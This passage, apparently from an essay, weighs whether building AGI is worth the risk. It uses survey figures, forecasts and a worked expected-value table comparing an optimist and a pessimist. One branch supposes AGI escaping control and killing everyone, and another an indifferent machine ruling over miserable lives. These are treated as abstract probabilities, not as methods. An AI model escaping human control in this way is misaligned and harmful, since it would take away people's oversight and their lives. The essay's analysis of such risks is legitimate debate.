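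The figure also doesn't fit Bostrom's formula, which counts only deaths. The survey question combines extinction with disempowerment, and disempowered people might live long and comfortable lives. The question also covers futures in which nobody builds superintelligence, and one of Hanania's readers observed that these make up much of the probability of survival. If superintelligence were the only source of the danger and had a 50% chance of being built, a 10% overall risk would mean a 20% risk once somebody built it. Another reader suggested that some people give low estimates because they expect governments to step in, so those estimates aren't evidence that government action is unnecessary.

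Other forecasts concern much smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. At the present death rate, 50 people die worldwide every 25 seconds. Such an event would be a tragedy and might change the law, but it would be little evidence of whether AGI was worth building.

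### Putting the branches together

A worked example can show which disagreements matter. Suppose AGI has a 20% chance of escaping control and killing everyone, a 30% chance of leaving a few people in charge, and a 50% chance of producing widely shared plenty. Those few feed everyone else but keep the new medicine to themselves, so most people live another 40 years. Under shared plenty, people live another 1,400. An optimist and a pessimist accept these probabilities but value the results differently:

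| Outcome | Probability | A year's worth to the optimist | A year's worth to the pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody controls AGI | 20% | Everyone is dead | Everyone is dead |
| A few control it | 30% | The same as now | Half as much as now |
| Shared plenty | 50% | 1.5 times as much as now | 70% as much as now |

With 3% discounting, life without AGI is worth 18.2 years. The optimist values building AGI at 29.9 years and the pessimist at 14.1, so only the optimist should build it. The pessimist should refuse even if engineers removed the risk of extinction and the other two outcomes kept the same relative odds, because building AGI would still be worth only 17.7 years. The optimist should accept an extinction risk of up to 51%.

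Without discounting, the gamble looks worthwhile even on the pessimist's estimates. Shared plenty alone contributes 0.5 × 1,400 × 0.7 = 490 years, compared with 40 years without AGI. To keep rejecting the gamble, the pessimist would have to believe that concern for future generations or consent outweighs this gain, or that such long lives are unlikely or nearly worthless.

The possibility of a fate worse than death also changes the calculation, because medicine that prolongs good lives could also prolong miserable ones. Suppose there is a 50% chance of 1,400 years as good as the present, and a smaller chance of 1,400 years of misery under a cruel ruler or an indifferent machine. If a miserable year is as bad as an ordinary year is good, the gamble is worthwhile as long as the chance of misery is below 47%. If a miserable year is ten times as bad, even a 5% chance is too high.
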